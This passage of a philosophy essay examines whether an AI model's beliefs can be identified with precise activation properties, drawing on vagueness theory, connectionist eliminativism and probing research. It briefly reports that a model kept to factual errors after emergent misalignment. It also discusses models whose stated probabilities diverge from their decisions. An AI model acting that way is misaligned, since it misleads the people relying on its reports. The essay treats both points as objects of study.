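Mole denies this assumption. In his example, a multinational takes over Jones's Brewery and moves production to a different site. There may be no answer to whether the new beer is the same beer as the old or a different beer under the same name. If there isn't, then even before the takeover it was indeterminate whether "is Jones's beer" referred to a property that requires the original manufacturing process or to one that doesn't. Yet a drinker who said "This is Jones's beer" of a pint before the takeover said something true.

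Pointing at the beer doesn't remove the indeterminacy. If someone points at an old pint and then at a new one and says "This beer is the same beer as this beer", her sentence is indeterminate. If she points at the old pint both times, the sentence is plainly true, although it is still unsettled which property makes something "the same beer".

Mole explains this with supervaluationism, which counts a sentence as true if it is true however its vague terms are made precise. The sentence about one pint is true whichever precise meaning "same beer" is given. "There is a property to which 'is Jones's beer' refers" is also true, because the phrase refers to some property each time. But it does not refer to the same property every time, so it is not true of any particular property that the phrase refers to it. Bermúdez's objection therefore fails at the step from "there is a material property to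 which 'is in pain' refers" to "it is definitely true of this one that the phrase refers to it".

Supervaluationists already accept that there is a lowest score at which a model believes, even though no particular score is definitely the lowest. They can likewise accept that "there is such a property" is true even though no particular property definitely makes it true. This may seem strange, but anyone who finds it unacceptable already has a reason to reject supervaluationism, whatever they think about pain.

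The reply is easy to carry over to "believes" and the probe. Suppose that the admissible cut-offs for "believes" run from 0.4 to 0.6, and that the river model is in a state with a score of 0.5. Three of the cut-offs are enough to see what happens:

| Sentence | Cut-off 0.45 | Cut-off 0.50 | Cut-off 0.55 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model believes that the Danube is longer. | true | false | false | neither true nor false |
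| Believing this is having a score above 0.45. | true | false | false | neither true nor false |
| Believing this is having a score above 0.50. | false | true | false | neither true nor false |
| There is a cut-off such that believing this is having a score above it. | true | true | true | true |

The limits 0.4 and 0.6 are more exact than any real ones because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it can itself be unclear whether something is a borderline case. Widening the range to start at 0.38 or end at 0.62 would change which models count as clear believers, but the last row of the table would still be true.

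On this view, the argument from vagueness doesn't establish its conclusion. "Believing is not the same as having a score above 0.50" is false if the cut-off is 0.50, so it isn't true on every cut-off. A defender of type identity can say that believing is having a score above some exact cut-off, but she can't truthfully say what number that cut-off is. Similarly, Mole says that Papineau's identity claim about pain was never a hypothesis about any particular material property.

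The extension to belief also needs an assumption that isn't needed for pain. Papineau's "material" covers physical properties, structural properties and relations to the environment, so every candidate for pain is material. "Activation-level property" is much narrower. Suppose that some admissible precisifications of "believes" are cut-offs on a probe, while others are cut-offs on how many phrasings of a question the model answers correctly, or require that the model's training had some causal connection with the Danube. Then "believing is some activation-level property" is true on the first of these and false on the others, so it isn't true overall. Under supervaluationism, we could still say that believing is some exactly specifiable property, but we could place that property in the activations only if speakers' usage had already ruled out everything else. Schwitzgebel's dispositional account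 suggests that it has not.

### Whether the vagueness belongs to the word or the property

Under each cut-off in the table, "believes" picks out an exact property. The word therefore has borderline cases, but the property has none under any cut-off. The argument from vagueness is valid only if "believing has borderline cases" is a claim about the property, but all the evidence for that claim concerns the word.

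Perkins defends this diagnosis in detail in *Vagueness and the Philosophy of Perception*. Suppose it is vague whether 20 is a small number. Perkins describes a range of exact properties, such as being less than 18, less than 19 and less than 21, rather than a single blurry property of smallness, and says that it is vague which of them "small" expresses. The number 20 is a borderline case because it has some of these properties and lacks others. For each property, it is not vague whether 20 has it.

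Many people find this hard to accept. If it is vague whether 20 has smallness, surely there is something, namely smallness, such that it is vague whether 20 has it? But similar inferences fail elsewhere. There might have been more than eight planets, so it is contingent whether the number of planets is eight. There is no number, however, of which it is contingent whether that number is eight, because eight could not have been any other number. Perkins then gives an example with vagueness. Let "Fuzzy" be a name for the last small number. It is vague whether Fuzzy is 20, but no number is such that it is vague whether that number is 20. The number 19 clearly isn't 20, and 20 clearly is. (Perkins relies here on an argument by Gareth Evans that identity is never vague.)

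Some philosophers believe that properties themselves can be vague. *Varieties of Vagueness* calls this "metaphysical" vagueness, where there is no determinate fact about whether an object has a property. *Is the World Vague?* holds that many properties are vague, and warns that anyone who accepts only exact ones will end up denying obvious facts, such as that a bald man is bald. This warning doesn't apply to Perkins, since a man with no hair has every exact property that "bald" might express and is therefore definitely bald.

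Perkins also argues against blurry properties. Suppose that properties are identical whenever they have exactly the same instances. It is vague whether smallness has the same instances as the property of being less than 20, so it would be vague whether they are the same property, but identity is never vague. The supposition is controversial, because being a creature with a heart and being a creature with a kidney could have the same instances and still seem to be two properties. Perkins therefore turns to a version that compares instances across all possible worlds. Even if blurry properties are not refuted, someone who accepts them must still show that "believes" is vague *because* it stands for one. *Vagueness, Language, and Ontology* accepts vague objects but doubts that they account for much of the imprecision in language.

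If believing is itself a vague property, the argument from vagueness is sound, and believing is not a precise property of a network's activations. The argument does not settle whether believing is a vague property of the same network.

Epistemicists avoid the problem differently, by holding that "believes" has a sharp boundary that we cannot know. On their view, a borderline case has a definite answer that we can't discover. Perhaps nobody can know whether a model with a score of 0.5 believes something, although anyone can check whether its score is above 0.4837. This difference doesn't show that believing and having a score above 0.4837 are two properties, just as people's ignorance of electricity didn't show that lightning was something other than an electrical discharge. An epistemicist can therefore accept that believing is having a score above 0.4837, or above some other number, but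 she must add that we could never know which number is right, even if a laboratory happened to announce the correct one.

For degree theorists, Leibniz's law does rule out a simple cut-off. If a model believes something to degree 0.5, and everything has a score above 0.5 either to degree 1 or to degree 0, then these are different properties. But degree theorists could identify believing with a graded property that a state with score s has to degree

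(s − 0.4) / 0.2

for scores between 0.4 and 0.6, with degree 0 below that range and degree 1 above it. A score of 0.45 gives 0.25, and 0.5 gives 0.5. This is an exact function of the activations, and it has intermediate cases where "believes" does. The straight line would need a defence here too.

A weaker conclusion survives wherever the vagueness lies. Perkins proves a theorem that one can write as

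Δ(A ↔ B) → (∇A ↔ ∇B)

where Δ means "it is definite that", ∇ means "it is vague whether" and ↔ means "if and only if". Let A be "the model believes that the Danube is longer" and B "its score is above 0.5". Suppose it were definite that A is true if and only if B is. A model with a score of 0.7 definitely has a score above 0.5, so it would definitely believe. A model with a score of 0.3 would definitely not believe. Since every score is definitely above 0.5 or definitely not, there would be no borderline believers. There are some, so it is not definite that believing and having a score above 0.5 go together. The same holds for any other exact condition.

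Perkins reasons in a similar way against representationalism, the theory that having a certain visual experience amounts to representing things as having certain properties. If it is vague which shade of red someone represents a canvas as having, but not vague which experience she is having, then having that experience is not definitely equivalent to representing a particular shade. Perkins thinks a representationalist could reply that the theory is true but not definitely true, though this reply has its own difficulties. A type identity theorist could say the same about belief, but if she is a supervaluationist, whether she can depends on which version she accepts. On the usual version, described in Roberts's *Supervaluationism Without Gaps* (2013), borderline claims are never true, which rules the reply out. But Perkins reports that fewer supervaluationists now equate truth with definite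 truth, and those who don't can allow that one particular identity is true, although it is indefinite which one.

### When the neural term is vague too

The argument from vagueness works against identifying belief with an exact property, such as a probe score. But researchers would often prefer to state an identity in terms such as "feature" and "circuit", which have borderline cases themselves. The argument doesn't apply to the claim that believing something is having a truth feature that marks it as true. That identity is definitely true, however, only if believing something and having such a feature have the same borderline cases.

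In *Counterfactuals* (1973), David Lewis described how two vague concepts can vary together. He explained sentences of the form "if this had happened, that would have happened" by the similarity of other possible worlds to ours. For example, whether Caesar would have used the atom bomb or catapults if he had commanded in the Korean War depends on whether we give more importance to the weapons of that war or to what Caesar knew. Both "similar" and "would have" are vague, but deciding which similarities matter also settles what Caesar would have done.

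"Believes" and "marks as true" could be linked in the same way. Suppose the admissible cut-offs for "believes" run from 700 to 950 correct answers out of 1,000, and those for "marks as true" run from a score of 0.4 to 0.6. Suppose also that choosing one cut-off fixes the other, so that 700 goes with 0.4, 825 with 0.5 and 950 with 0.6. A model with 850 correct answers and a score of 0.52 is then at the same point on both scales, so it passes both cut-offs or neither, whichever pair we choose. It is therefore true that the model believes the claim if and only if its feature marks the claim as true, although neither half of that sentence is true or false by itself. If we could choose the cut-offs separately, we could combine 800 with 0.58. The model would then believe the claim without having a feature that marks it as true, so the equivalence would not hold on every choice of cut-offs.

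Lewis had a reason to expect a link between the cut-offs of his two concepts, because he was explaining one in terms of the other. But people who have never heard of activations use "believes" well, and nothing in their usage links its cut-offs to those for a feature. A researcher could link them by stipulation, but she would then be proposing a new use of "believes". Even linked cut-offs don't help if measurements of the belief and the feature disagree. After emergent misalignment, Llama often stood by factual errors whose probe scores had hardly risen, which counts against this particular match.

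Antony (2006), in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness*, argues in the opposite direction. He claims that if our concept of a conscious state is sharp, and correct in being so, then common versions of the identity theory, of functionalism (which defines mental states by what they do) and of dualism are false, because they connect consciousness with complex physical or functional properties. For example, if consciousness consisted in a certain exchange of signals between brain areas, removing the connections one by one would presumably produce borderline cases of that exchange, but a sharp concept of consciousness would allow no borderline cases of being conscious. Antony gives reasons for taking the sharpness of the concept seriously, but his main conclusion is only the conditional. Papineau would reject the premise that the concept is sharp, because he doubts that the phrase "something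 it is like to be" draws a sharp line through a series that includes cats, fish, slugs, plants and stones. The case for a sharp concept of belief is even weaker, except to an epistemicist, who would say that the complex physical property has a sharp boundary too.

### Whether rival candidates compete as causes

Mole also offers Papineau a more cautious position that doesn't require supervaluationism as a general theory. Papineau could say only that pain is identical with a material property on every acceptable way of making the terms precise. Mole thinks this gives up nothing important. Papineau identified pain with something material to explain how pain can have effects, and Mole argues that causal claims need not exclude one another if they differ only in how we make their terms precise.

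This is convincing for different cut-offs on one scale. Suppose the river model scores 0.9 and answers "Yes". It has both the property of scoring above 0.45 and that of scoring above 0.55. If two people shoot at a window and it breaks, we can ask whose bullet broke it. We can't similarly ask which of the two properties produced the "Yes", because whatever scores above 0.55 also scores above 0.45.

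However, a candidate can fail to be a cause even if it doesn't compete with the others. The later layers of a network take the activations as input, and their computation doesn't use a researcher's cut-off. Suppose that raising the score from 0.49 to 0.51 raised the probability of "Yes" only from 0.62 to 0.63, while raising the score to 0.9 brought the probability to 0.97. Then the exact score would explain the answer much better than the fact that it exceeded 0.5.

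Candidates that include a system's history are a bigger problem. Papineau mentions beings that are internally just like us but came together by chance in a swamp. He notes that, on most materialist theories of representation, they would not represent what we represent, because they have never had the right connections with the world. A network assembled by chance, with the same weights and activations as the river model, would also answer "Yes" to its question. If one admissible precisification of "believes" requires training on texts about rivers, it is hard to see what that history adds to the activations as a cause of the answer. "It answered 'Yes' because it believed that the Danube is longer" might then be true on some precisifications and false on others. Mole's claim is therefore safer when precisifications differ over a cut-off than when they differ over the kind of property.

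### What supervenience keeps

Even if no exact property is definitely the property of believing, belief may depend entirely on exact facts. It may supervene on a system's weights and activations, together with any relevant surroundings and history. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* describes determination as the converse of supervenience, so the exact facts would determine the beliefs.

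Even if belief is vague, two systems that are alike in all the exact facts must both be clear believers, both be clear non-believers or both be borderline cases. For example, two states with a score of 0.5 fall on the same side of every cut-off, so if one is a borderline case of belief, the other must be too. Supervaluationists, epistemicists and people who think properties themselves can be blurry can all accept this.

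However, supervenience seems to lead back to identity. We could describe every possible exact state in which a system believes that the Danube is longer, and join the descriptions with "or". By supervenience, a system believes that the Danube is longer if and only if it satisfies this enormous description. Each part of the description is exact, so the whole appears to be exact too, and belief would coincide with an exact property.

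Nobody can say exactly which states belong in the description. States with a score of 0.7 go in and states with a score of 0.3 stay out, but it is vague whether states with a score of 0.5 go in. Each cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6 produces a different exact description, and it is vague which of these describes the states in which a system believes. The phrase "all the states in which it believes" is as vague as "believes". So there is an exact property that coincides with belief, just as there was a property to which "is Jones's beer" referred, but no particular property definitely coincides with belief.

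Supervenience still implies that when a model stops believing that the Danube is longer, something has changed in its weights, its activations or the other facts on which belief depends. A researcher can look for that change, but supervenience gives her no reason to expect the same change in a second model that lost the same belief.

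## Whether networks that share a belief have anything neural in common

If every model that lost its belief about the Danube changed in a different way, "believes that the Danube is longer" might not correspond to any neural property, even a vague one. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that no such property exists in neural networks of a certain kind, and that if human memory works as these networks do, people have no beliefs.

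Eliminativism about something is the view that it doesn't exist. Nearly everyone, for example, is an eliminativist about witches. Ramsey and colleagues argued only that if human memory works like their networks, then people have no beliefs, and they left open whether it does work that way. Anyone who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can therefore accept their argument and conclude that human memory doesn't work like their networks. Stich, in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, had already predicted "very radical" consequences if connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks, succeeded across a broad range of psychology.

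### Propositional modularity

Ramsey and colleagues start from people's ordinary assumption that beliefs and desires are functionally discrete and semantically interpretable, and that they help cause other attitudes and behaviour. They call this assumption propositional modularity.

Attitudes are functionally discrete if someone can gain or lose them one at a time. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. But Egan (1995) notes in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that if Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something and that nobody can ring him, so beliefs probably come and go in small clusters.

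Beliefs are semantically interpretable because they have content, and in folk psychology, our everyday way of explaining one another, we use this content to make predictions. Someone who believes that snow in the mountains will make the train late, and then learns that there is snow in the mountains, will typically conclude that the train will be late. This makes "believes that the train will be late" a projectable predicate, meaning that its past instances support predictions about new ones. "Made of copper" is also projectable, since if several copper wires conduct electricity, the next one probably will too. "Lying on this desk" isn't projectable in this way, because finding that three things on the desk conduct electricity gives us little reason to think a fourth will.

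The causal assumption is the most demanding. Suppose Inspector Clouseau hears a butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, so he infers that the butler is lying. Either belief would have been enough, but we ordinarily assume that there is a fact about whether Clouseau used one, the other, or both. He may have known about the hotel for months without thinking of it this time.

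Most earlier models of memory can represent this fact. In a semantic network, for example, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it contains. A programmer can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing the rest, and can check whether a particular search reached it.

### Networks A and B

Ramsey and colleagues then built a network, Network A, that has no such nodes. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It receives a proposition as 16 zeros and ones, the first eight for the animal and the last eight for the feature. "Dogs have fur" is encoded as 11000011 00001111. The training set contained ten true propositions, such as "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Cats have fins". A procedure called backpropagation adjusted the weights until the output was above .9 for every true proposition and below .1 for every false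 one.

If each unit is connected to every unit in the next layer, the network has 64 weights leading into the hidden units, four leading into the output unit, and five biases, which are constants that units add to their sums. The network uses these same 73 numbers for all 16 propositions. Network A also generalized beyond its training set, correctly answering "true" to "Cats have legs" and "false" to "Cats have scales".

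Network B had the same design as Network A, but its training set contained one more true proposition, "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and none of the differences could be labelled as the belief that fish have eggs.

Ramsey and colleagues drew two conclusions. One is that no part of Network A stores any single proposition, so it makes no sense to ask whether its representation of "dogs have fur" helped to cause a particular output. The other is that all the networks that store "dogs have fur", including A, B and any number trained on slightly different lists, share no projectable feature that a connectionist could describe. To a connectionist, they are just "a chaotically disjunctive set", meaning this network, or that one, or that one, and so on.

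Neither conclusion implies the other. Every network might have a separate part for each belief, but the kind of part might be completely different in each network. Or all the networks might share a property that belongs to each network as a whole. Type identity requires a shared property but not a separate part for each belief.

The comparison between A and B is also weaker than it looks. Training usually starts from random weights, so a second network trained on the same 16 propositions as A could also differ from A throughout. We can't tell from the differences alone how many are due to the extra proposition. We could also swap two hidden units, together with their connections and biases, without changing the function the network computes. Four hidden units can be arranged in 24 orders, so up to 24 different lists of 73 numbers describe the same network.

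### Which of Clouseau's beliefs did the work

A computer may scatter the parts of a sentence across its memory, but someone who understands the system can still erase that sentence without erasing any others. Critics suggested that Network A might store propositions in a similar way. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that discovering such hidden storage would seriously undermine their argument, but they saw no good reason to expect it.

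There is now somewhat more reason to expect networks that share a belief to have something neural in common. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment on singular and plural verbs, which suggests that information spread over thousands of activations can still be removed by itself. But grammatical number is a general feature that the model uses in almost every sentence, and a belief about one train may be harder to separate from other information.

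Another suggestion was that the belief that dogs have fur is the hidden units' activation pattern when the network receives that proposition. In Network A this pattern was (21, 75, 73, 12). Ramsey and colleagues replied that the pattern exists only while the network is processing the proposition, but most of us have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials while hardly ever thinking about it.

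The network has lasting beliefs if we count the pattern as an occurrent belief and the disposition to produce it as a dispositional belief, much as Chalmers locates the two in activations and weights. Ramsey and colleagues think these lasting beliefs are the wrong kind. The dispositions to produce different patterns all depend on the same weights, so there is no obvious sense in which one was active in an inference while another was not.

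Language models can avoid part of this problem. If a conversation mentions both the closed hotel and the cancelled train, the model has separate activation vectors for the two sentences, and researchers can ask which ones its answer depended on. The model can also use a new fact as soon as someone states it, without any change in its weights, whereas critics of Network A complained that it would need massive retraining to learn what Henry can learn from a single remark. But if the model learned about the hotel and the train during training, and the conversation mentions neither, both facts are stored in the same weights and the original problem remains.

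The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a way to identify which beliefs caused an action, even if the brain doesn't store beliefs as separate parts. As Stich describes it in *Do True Believers Exist?*, a belief caused an action if the agent would not have performed the action without that belief. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999, the British emergency number. She wouldn't have dialled if she hadn't believed there had been a crash, but she would still have dialled if she hadn't believed that cats have fur. Her belief about the crash is therefore a cause of the call, and her belief about cats isn't.

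Stich replies that the test fails when an outcome is overdetermined, meaning that something else would have produced it anyway. Suppose Clouseau used only his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and still concluded that the butler was lying. Clark's test then wrongly implies that the belief about the train was not a cause. This is a serious objection because people often have several beliefs that would lead them to the same conclusion.

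We could change the test to ask what Clouseau would have inferred if he had lacked the belief about the train while the belief about the hotel stayed as inactive as it actually was. He would not have inferred that the butler was lying, so the test now gives the right answer. But to apply this test to a network, we would have to remove one belief while keeping the other inactive, which requires the network to keep them separate in some way. The improved test therefore requires some of the discreteness that Clark wanted to do without.

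Even the original test is unclear for Network A. Many changes to its weights would stop it from answering "true" to "Dogs have fur". Some would also change its answer about cats, and others its answers about fish. We can't say what the network would have done without the belief that dogs have fur until we choose one of these changes.

Clark later rejected the idea that folk psychology must treat beliefs as straightforward causes. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, explains that Clark came close to Daniel Dennett's view that anything is a believer if we can reliably predict a wide range of its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Clark added that a believer must be capable of conscious experience and of judging that it has misapplied a concept in the past. Stich is fairly sure that his cat can't make such a judgment, but says that several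 members of his family would insist that it has beliefs.

### Egan's minimal reading of folk psychology

Egan assumes that beliefs are internal causes, but argues that folk psychology includes no claim about how a brain or network realises them. On her minimal reading, it consists of generalisations such as this one: if someone wants something and believes that a certain action is the only way to get it, then, other things being equal, she will perform that action. Such generalisations describe beliefs by their typical causes and effects, without referring to units or weights.

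She supports this with evidence from developmental psychology. Children have the concepts of belief, desire and intention by the age of six or seven, but there is no evidence that they have any view about how beliefs are stored. Her reading still excludes some systems, such as a robot whose limbs and mouth are controlled from a distance by Martian scientists. Even if the robot behaved exactly like a human being, its behaviour would come from the Martians' beliefs and desires, not its own.

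Egan then identifies a gap in the argument about Network A. Even if no separate part represents "dogs have fur", it doesn't follow that the representation has no effects, unless only separate parts can have effects. A representation spread over the whole network could still affect the output. For comparison, she argues that geneticists can treat the gene for sickle-cell anaemia as a single cause even if the structure that realises it has no special significance in biochemistry. The example is unfortunate, because biochemists traced the disease to a single changed amino acid in the 1950s.

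For example, two banks may both record that a customer has 500 euros but store the record in different software on different machines. An engineer who looked only at the voltages might find nothing in common between the two records. Yet the balance explains why each bank approved a payment of 400 euros and refused one of 600.

I think this shows that a belief could be a cause without being a separate part of the network, but it leaves open which of Clouseau's two beliefs was the cause. Egan also grants that folk psychology is committed to something like propositional modularity. She cites a simple distributed network, described by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, in which a single representation can be added or removed. This shows that distributed storage is compatible with discrete beliefs, but not that large trained networks have both.

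The bank balance example does not support type identity. On Egan's view, two models can believe the same thing even if they have no neural property in common, but in that case believing it is not a neural property.

### What the networks that store "dogs have fur" share

The problem can arise even within one network. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, held that the numbers in connectionist models correspond to features finer than the concepts we consciously use. In one of his examples, a network represents coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar by three different patterns. No single part represents coffee in all three patterns, but the parts that represent it in each have what Smolensky calls a family resemblance.

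The philosopher Martin Davies thinks such a network may not be a thinker in the ordinary sense. If we infer that Oscar is unmarried because he is a bachelor, and then infer the same about Elmer, we use the same grasp of the concept "bachelor" both times. According to Davies, this requires a common mechanism behind both inferences. Egan replies that folk psychology implies at most the common grasp, and that the mechanism is a question for cognitive scientists.

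A family resemblance also has more structure than a chaotic list. If the patterns for coffee are closer to one another than to the patterns for tea, we can describe what they share as closeness to an average coffee pattern. Someone would have to choose a cutoff, but the same is true of most scientific terms.

In "On the Projectable Predicates of Connectionist Psychology: A Case for Belief" (1995), Smolensky defended belief as a projectable predicate of networks. Stich and Ted Warfield replied to him and Clark. The basic question is whether the networks that store a proposition share something that we can state exactly. This is easiest to answer for a network without hidden units.

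Such a network outputs "true" if

w·x + b > c

where w is the list of the network's weights, x is the code for the proposition, b is the bias and c is the value that the sum must exceed for the output to pass .9. The formula looks like that of a linear probe, but here x stays fixed and the weights vary from network to network. The code for "Dogs have fur" has a 1 in eight places. A network of this kind therefore stores the proposition if and only if the eight weights at those places, plus the bias, add up to more than c.

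Networks with very different weights can share this simple property. If we averaged the weights and biases of two networks that have it, the resulting network would have it too, so the set of networks with this property is not chaotic.

A network without hidden units can't learn what Network A learned. It adds a contribution from the animal, a contribution from the feature, and the bias. "Dogs have legs" must score higher than "Fish have legs", so dogs must contribute more than fish. But "Fish have scales" must also score higher than "Dogs have scales", which requires fish to contribute more than dogs, so no set of weights can meet both requirements.

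Hidden units solve this problem because they can respond to combinations of animal and feature. The networks that store "dogs have fur" still share an exact property, which is that their 73 numbers give an output above .9 for that input. But the formula for this property is more complicated, and averaging two networks that have the property may give one that lacks it.

This property supports one general prediction, which bears on whether it is projectable. Another network of the same design will answer "true" to "Dogs have fur" if it is successfully trained on a list that includes that proposition. Ramsey and colleagues themselves give a similar generalisation as an example of a law in older theories of memory: people who are told that the policeman arrested the hippie will, with a certain probability, remember it.

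But we also expect a belief to help us predict what someone will do. If Anna believes that dogs have fur and that fur makes her brother sneeze, we can predict that she won't buy him a dog. Network A can only answer "true" or "false", so its shared property supports no such predictions. The property also depends on the design and input code of these networks. Network A and a language model obviously share only the fact that both answer yes when asked whether dogs have fur, which describes their behaviour, not their weights or activations.

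So Ramsey and colleagues were wrong if they meant that these networks share nothing we can state exactly. It is more plausible that the networks share nothing that could serve as a belief in a theory of the mind.

### How wrong a theory can be before its terms refer to nothing

Even if human brains violate propositional modularity and folk psychology is badly wrong about beliefs, beliefs might still exist. Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but Copernicus didn't conclude that the planets Ptolemy described were unreal. Chemists, on the other hand, rejected phlogiston altogether instead of saying that it was oxygen and that earlier chemists had been mistaken about its properties.

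Ramsey and colleagues admitted that no general rule separates these cases. They proposed comparing the things in the old theory with those in the new one and concluding that the old ones don't exist if the difference is deep enough, though they called that conclusion a "judgment call".

Stich soon came to think that there may be no fact about whether this judgment is correct. We need a theory of what makes a word refer to something to infer "there are no beliefs" from "folk psychology is mistaken about beliefs". According to a simple description theory, "belief" refers to whatever fits all or nearly all of what folk psychology says about beliefs. But every theory contains some mistakes, and if a few mistakes were enough to make a theory's terms refer to nothing, hardly anything we now believe in would exist.

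The philosopher William Lycan prefers a theory in which a word refers to whatever has the right causal and historical relation to our use of it. "Belief" could then refer to a kind of inner state even if we were wrong about most of its properties. But this theory seems too permissive, because by the same reasoning phlogiston might exist and be oxygen.

In 1990, Ramsey and colleagues thought that the right theory of reference must lie between these two. Stich later objected that philosophers test such theories against our intuitions about what words refer to, and that we lack clear intuitions in just these cases. He suggests imagining that scientists replace the claims of a theory we accept, one after another, and asking at each step whether its central term still refers to anything. In his experience, most people no longer have a clear opinion once the theory is seriously mistaken. If so,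 and if folk psychology is as mistaken as eliminativists say, then "there are no beliefs" is neither true nor false.

This resembles a sorites series in which each step removes one claim from a theory. A supervaluationist could say that "belief" refers to something on some precisifications of "refers" and to nothing on others. This indeterminacy is more radical than the earlier one about cut-offs for "believes", because there it was true on every precisification that some models believe that the Danube is longer.

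Stich also thinks the answer might not matter even if there were one. The causal chain connecting "Rebecca" to his daughter is quite different from the one connecting "quark" to quarks, and he thinks both count as reference only because our intuitions group them together. We could define a slightly different relation under which "believes" did apply to people, and he sees no reason to care more about the relation we happen to call reference.

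His argument depends on a claim about people's intuitions, and he admits that he lacks the data for a really persuasive defence of it. Stich later complained that philosophers, himself included, had been making claims about what ordinary people think without testing them. The argument also applies only if folk psychology is seriously wrong. If Egan is right that folk psychology makes no claims about how beliefs are stored, finding that Network A stores them all together would not show that folk psychology is wrong.

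### Whether separately trained models share a geometry

In 1990 researchers had little to compare except toy networks. There are now many large models, trained separately on overlapping collections of text and images, and researchers have asked whether they develop similar representations. We can compare the relations among each model's activation vectors, but not individual activations, because unit 12 in one model has no special connection with unit 12 in another.

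Suppose that two invented models each have two activations, with these vectors for three words:

| Word | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| cat | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| fish | (0, 3) | (−3, 0) |

None of the numbers match, but if we multiply two vectors the way a probe does, both models give 6 for dog and cat, 3 for cat and fish, and 0 for dog and fish. G's vectors are F's vectors turned by 90 degrees, so the words have the same arrangement in both models. Measures of kernel alignment compare tables of similarities like these, usually for many inputs.

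Huh and colleagues used such measures in 2024 to support what they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, report that alignment in this study increased as models became bigger and better, even between models with different designs and between text and image models. Huh and colleagues suggested that the models become more alike because they all approximate the structure of one underlying reality.

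If this were right, networks that share a belief might have much more in common than Ramsey and colleagues supposed. But as Landau and Keren explain, larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlations, which can make them look aligned. When Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, though some more modest, local similarities remained.

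Landau and Keren themselves object that alignment doesn't determine what any of the vectors represent. They use a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state usually occurs when a system sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in bad light. We could say the state represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, or that it represents dogs-or-horses-in-bad-light and is always right. Both descriptions would also fit a second system with exactly the same pattern of responses, so the similarity between the systems doesn't show which is correct. Landau and Keren think we also need to know how the rest of the system uses the state.

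Two networks can have aligned activations without sharing a belief. They could have identical activation vectors up to the last layer but output weights with opposite signs, so that one answers "Yes" whenever the other answers "No". Their vectors would be perfectly aligned, but we wouldn't say that they share a belief about the Danube. Alignment is also normally averaged over many inputs, so two models that arranged thousands of sentences in the same way and differed only in where they placed the one about the Danube would still score as almost perfectly aligned.

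So the evidence counts against the idea that separately trained networks are always internally chaotic relative to one another, but it doesn't identify anything shared by all and only the models with a particular belief. A score on a linear probe is a more direct candidate. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted one probe to Llama and another to Qwen by the same method. The probes have different weights, but both models can have the property "scores above 0.5 on a probe fitted by this method". That property isn't defined purely by activations, because the method requires someone to say which of the sentences used to fit the probe are true.

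Even models with a common origin can differ in this respect. Character training, for example, rotated Llama's truth direction by a large angle. A fixed direction may therefore stop working after further training, while a probe refitted by the same method may still work.

To find out whether such a property is projectable, we would have to test it on models that weren't used to choose it. For example, researchers could take forty separately trained models, only some of which consistently treat the Danube as longer when they answer questions and plan river cruises. They could choose a method and a cut-off using twenty of them, then use only the internal scores of the other twenty to predict which of those would plan the cruise correctly. If the predictions were right, and stayed right for other beliefs and new designs, these models would not be a chaotically disjunctive set. If the researchers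 had to change the method for every new model, Ramsey and colleagues' description would still fit.

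## Precise substitutes for "believes"

If a method picked out the models that plan the cruise correctly, and kept working for other beliefs and new designs, researchers would want to use it even where ordinary speakers disagreed with its results. They could propose its score as a replacement for "believes" instead of claiming that the score is what people have always meant by the word. People accepted a similar replacement for "cold". A metal railing in winter feels colder than the wooden bench beside it, but people still trust a thermometer that gives the same reading for both.

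### Carnap's conditions

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this sort of replacement explication. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he set four requirements for the new concept. It must be similar enough to the old one to take its place in most cases. The rules for using it must be exact. It must be fruitful, which for an empirical concept means it appears in many general laws. It should be as simple as the other requirements allow.

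Carnap did not require an explication to be closely similar to the everyday concept it replaces. Whales were once clear cases of fish in everyday speech, but zoologists excluded them because the remaining animals have far more in common. An explication can therefore reclassify a clear case, whereas a precisification cannot.

Someone who offers an explication of "believes" can therefore ignore the argument from vagueness, since she doesn't claim that believing was a precise property all along. But she has to show that her predicate is fruitful, so it should be projectable. P. F. Strawson objected that explication changes the subject, because people puzzled by an ordinary concept learn nothing about it from being given another one. The objection has some force here, since a user who asks whether a chatbot really believes that two medicines are safe together wants to know whether it would stand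 by the claim and act on it. A probe score answers his question only if he can infer both of those things from it.

### Degrees of confidence

The best-known substitute for belief is what philosophers now call credence, which is how strongly someone believes something on a scale from 0 to 1. In 1926 Frank Ramsey (not the Ramsey who wrote about Network A) proposed measuring it by the bets the person would accept. A rational person's credences obey the laws of probability, so her credence in a claim and her credence in its negation add up to 1.

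A payment rule can give someone a reason to report her credence in a claim honestly. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes one that uses the Brier score. She announces a number x and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If her credence is 0.7, she expects 79 cents from announcing 0.7, 75 from announcing 0.5 and 70 from announcing 1. In general, her expected payment is highest when x equals her credence.

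A language model can't receive the money, and nobody knows whether it would care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that researchers should look inside the model instead. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes another option, comparing what a model reports with what it decides. Suppose a model puts the chance of losing a 1,000-euro shipment at 30 per cent and then advises against insuring it for 100 euros. At 30 per cent, the expected loss is 300 euros, so if the model is trying to save money, it is probably not acting on that estimate.

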